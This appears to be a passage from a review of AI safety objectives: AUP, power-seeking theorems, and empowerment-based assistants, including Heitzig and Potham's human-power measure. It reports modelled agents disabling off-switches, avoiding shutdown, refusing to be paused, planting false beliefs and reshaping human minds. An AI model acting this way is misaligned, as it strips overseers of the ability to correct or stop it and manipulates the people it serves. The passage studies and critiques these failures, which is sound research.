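AUP is meant for an agent whose designers may have given it the wrong reward. A factory robot with a badly chosen reward might break an expensive machine before anyone can correct it. AUP therefore reduces the reward for any action that changes how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

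R is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal. ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the agent could score 10 on each of two auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and breaking the machine would lower one score to 6. The change is 4 out of 20, so the penalty is 0.2 × λ. The penalty would be the same if the action raised one score from 10 to 14.

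The penalty covers gains as well as losses because an agent that expects people to shut it down can improve its prospects on almost every auxiliary goal by disabling its off-switch. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designers want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random for a set of small gridworlds and found that as few as five could be enough to prevent side effects. But the simplest version of AUP still disabled its off-switch. It compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step and still being able to disable it. In a simplified case with one auxiliary goal, that comparison gives a penalty of 1, while comparing with actual shutdown gives 250 at the discount factor used in the experiments. To address this, Turner and colleagues compare outcomes several steps ahead.

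The designer also has to choose λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust it while the agent is running, with guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

AUP constrains an agent that is pursuing some other task, whereas increasing a person's control is a large part of an AvE assistant's task. An agent can avoid AUP's penalty by doing nothing, which would make an AvE assistant useless. AUP also doesn't require identifying a human or working out what that human can do, so any protection it gives people is indirect. Yang and colleagues object that AUP measures the agent's own ability to satisfy auxiliary goals, and so can overlook a bystander whose actions no longer make a difference. AUP would still detect some of these cases, because harming a bystander often changes what the agent itself could bring about, but it would miss those where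 the agent's own abilities are unaffected.

### Average success instead of bits

In a 2020 online discussion of AvE, one commenter strongly approved of the idea and described AUP as an indirect attempt to preserve human power. However, the commenter thought AvE should measure how well a person could achieve goals on average, and doubted that the approach would work for a superhuman AI that had to pick out a human from its surroundings.

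Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a measure of this kind, which they call power:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals R of [V_R(s) − R(s)]

V_R(s) is the maximum discounted reward an agent could collect from state s if its goal were R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front keeps the total from growing with the horizon. If every state is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, and an agent that can move at once to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3.

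When actions are reliable, like these, more options mean more power and more empowerment, but the two measures can disagree when they aren't. Suppose one person always gets whichever of two outcomes they choose. Another person can choose any of four outcomes, but gets the chosen one only 70% of the time and otherwise gets one of the other three at random. Each outcome is again worth a random amount between 0 and 1.

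| Situation | Empowerment | Average value obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes, always hit | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| Four outcomes, hit 70% of the time | 0.64 bits | 0.68 |

An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the first situation, and one that maximised power would choose the second. The second is slightly better for the person on average, but only if their goals are spread this evenly.

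Turner and colleagues also show that empowerment can fail to reflect how choices combine over time. Suppose a traveller picks one of two stopovers and then one of two destinations. Empowerment is 1 bit at the stopover and 1 bit at the destination, even if the choice of stopover determines the destination. Power is usually higher when the traveller can reach either destination from either stopover.

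In their basic forms, both measures ignore whether people can work out which choices to make. Choosing the right lottery ticket would win the jackpot, but nobody would say that a ticket buyer has the power to win it. Turner and colleagues therefore describe a variant that counts only the plans an agent can find. An assistant that used a basic form might give someone thousands of options and rate the person as powerful, even if that person would never find the good ones.

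### Why power is useful for most goals

The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* give a reason to expect that having more options helps with most goals. Suppose an agent can either shut down or keep running and settle in one of three other states. If four different rewards are shuffled among these four states in every possible way, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a quarter of the shuffles, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown in the other three quarters. The general proof uses the same idea to show that if one part of an environment contains a copy of another part, then for every goal that favours the smaller part, a shuffled version of that goal favours the larger one.

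The results cover optimal agents in finite, fully observable environments. They also give every shuffle equal weight, although designers don't choose goals by shuffling. In one small environment, the action that leads to more power (0.75 against 0.67) is optimal for only a third of goals. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption that agents behave optimally and extends the argument to many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing a parameter can redirect the agent to different outcomes.

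This is mostly encouraging for AvE, because the method relies on extra options being useful whatever the person wants. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* cites AvE as evidence that maximising human empowerment produces helpful behaviour.

But increasing a person's empowerment is also a goal, and an assistant could pursue it better with more money and computing power. It would also have a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't empower anyone while it is off. The theorems apply to most goals but not all, so they don't show that this particular goal leads to power seeking. Still, an assistant might gather a great deal of power in order to hand it over, and people would have to trust it to do so.

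They would also have to trust whoever controls the assistant. Myers and colleagues point out that their method could just as easily serve one chosen individual, and that reversing the sign of the reward would produce an agent that minimises someone's empowerment, which could be used to handicap political opponents, for example.

Ellis and colleagues note that training on human preferences may lead to power seeking and manipulation, and offer empowerment as an alternative. Their method, Empower, probably gives a model little reason to seek power, because it trains the model to copy short stretches of predictable text and never rewards it for acquiring anything. This protection comes from the copying, so ESR, which trains an assistant by trial and error to increase a person's influence over many steps, lacks it. The Empower experiments measured help with programming, so they could not show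 whether a more capable assistant would seek power.

### Cannell's case for empowerment as the main goal

The most ambitious argument for the idea comes from Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. Cannell argues that at least one of these statements must be true:

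- In realistic environments, agents with different goals do not generally end up seeking empowerment.
- Approximate empowerment is not useful as a built-in drive for AGI.
- AGI will not learn models of itself and of others.
- An altruistic AGI differs from a selfish one only in whose empowerment it maximises.

Cannell finds the first three implausible and therefore accepts the last. On this view, developers need to make an AGI maximise people's empowerment instead of its own, but they don't need to teach it a detailed model of human values, which will change over time anyway.

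Even if the last statement is true, it shows only that the two kinds of AGI could share most of their design, not that the altruistic one would be good for people or that developers could reliably build it. Cannell concedes that both kinds would seek power for themselves at first, which would make them hard to tell apart by what they say or do. He proposes testing them in closed simulations and inspecting their internal workings. Cannell adds that the ability to correct an AI matters only if the AI starts with the wrong goal, but developers would want that ability because they can't be sure it has the right one.

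Replies to the essay questioned whether people would like the results. Charlie Steiner objected that an AI trying to empower people would want them to accumulate resources rather than spend them. Another commenter compared an AI that spends Monday gathering resources for someone with one that spends Monday brainwashing that person to be more power-hungry. Both could leave the person with more power from Tuesday on, and the commenter could not see how the formula would distinguish the two cases.

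Cannell answered that an AI more capable than people would do better to create the wealth itself. That makes brainwashing inefficient in some circumstances, but it still doesn't count as a harm under the objective. Cannell also accepts that human minds could eventually become the limit on human empowerment, and that the AI would then try to change them. Cannell expects such changes to be mostly in people's long-term interest.

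Another critic pointed to AvE's lunar lander copilot, which tended to hover when the weight on empowerment was too high. The critic argued that people often want to commit to something that reduces their options, such as a submarine trip or being tied to a tree in a protest, and that a system that always maximised their empowerment would interfere with these choices.

Cannell replied that the copilot helped at other settings, and that the game was too short to show what empowerment favours in the long run. A real pilot with limited fuel would crash if the craft hovered for too long. Landing safely would let the pilot continue the mission for years, so an assistant with a long enough horizon would land.

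The critic responded that this still leaves the problem of choosing a horizon. An assistant with a short horizon would hover, while one with a long horizon would never let anyone spend their money. The critic argued that a goal that needs such careful adjustment is not safe to maximise.

The hovering is weak evidence for either side, because the copilot's reward used the variance proxy instead of empowerment. The critic's point about horizons has better support, since AvE was also sensitive to the horizon in Franzmeyer and colleagues' gridworld. Cannell accepts that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want, and suggests using learned human values for the rest. An AI built that way would have to do some of the goal inference that AvE was designed to avoid.

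Myers and colleagues raise the same conflict in their own discussion of risks. A family that has a child gives up many options, including where to go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having one. A longer horizon doesn't obviously help, since raising a child limits the parents' options for many years.

### Measuring power by possible goals

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham have tried to design a better objective. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start with a list of goals that a person might have. For each goal g, the robot estimates V_g, the chance that the person would achieve it if they tried. The estimate allows for habits, mistakes and mistaken expectations about other people. The person's power is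 then

W = log₂ Σ V_g^ζ

where the sum runs over all the possible goals and ζ is a number above 1, usually 2. A person who can reliably achieve any one of k goals has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment. Setting ζ above 1 favours reliability. In the earlier example, two certain outcomes give 1 bit, while four outcomes with a 70% hit rate give 0.97 bits, so this measure sides with empowerment, but only just.

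For a group of people, the robot's score at a given moment rises and falls with

−Σ 2^(−ξW)

where the sum runs over people and ξ controls how strongly the robot favours those with little power. With ξ at 1, two people who have 1 bit each give a score of −1. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, that person alone contributes −1, and no gain for the other person can bring the total back up to −1.

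Heitzig and Potham (2026) show in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that this protection weakens in larger groups. It protects one person against gains to k others who each start with 1 bit only if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. When ξ is 1, the robot would raise its score by taking away one person's last choice if that gave two others more than 2 bits each. Protecting one person against a thousand others would require ξ to be about 10.

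The robot maximises its score "softly", meaning it chooses better-scoring actions more often but doesn't always choose the best one. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, and hope soft maximisation will keep the robot from pushing those aspects to extremes.

Most of their findings about behaviour come from very simple models. Someone who makes mistakes can lose power when a menu is too long, so the robot offers about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β describes how reliably the person picks the option they want. When β and ζ are both 2, that is about six options. An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible. The robot also asks for confirmation when mistakes are likely. In the 2026 model, it asks once and then obeys when the error rate is 10% and delay matters little.

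Some of the other predictions are more worrying. The robot usually lets people pause it, but not if it expects them to pause it too often or if they depend heavily on its help. In most cases it disables a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently end that help. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them cooperate, or gain more power than the people it serves by making discoveries that only it can use. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such behaviour is undesirable, since the robot does these things only when they increase total human power. But the robot estimates that total using its own model, and if the model is wrong, it might disable the button that people need to stop it.

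The only experiment, reported in the 2025 paper, had one robot and one simulated human in a gridworld. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the human's way without knowing the human's goal. Because it included only one human, the experiment could not test the fairness rule.

The 2026 paper derives most of the formulas from stated principles, which gives them a firmer mathematical basis. One principle is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should raise the total. Someone who rejects the principles has no reason to accept the formulas. The formula for achieving a single goal is still chosen for simplicity. Heitzig and Potham leave practical tests to a companion paper, and they haven't proved that their 2025 learning method always settles on a stable policy.

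The result also depends on which goals are on the list. If every arrangement of a board of switches counts as a separate goal, this robot would make the same mistake as the one described by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a convenient but inaccurate set of goals or model of human behaviour could lead to "wishful thinking", and call for independent researchers to look for ways to make the approach fail. They also expect that deciding who counts as human will be difficult, a concern similar to the one the commenter raised about AvE in 2020.
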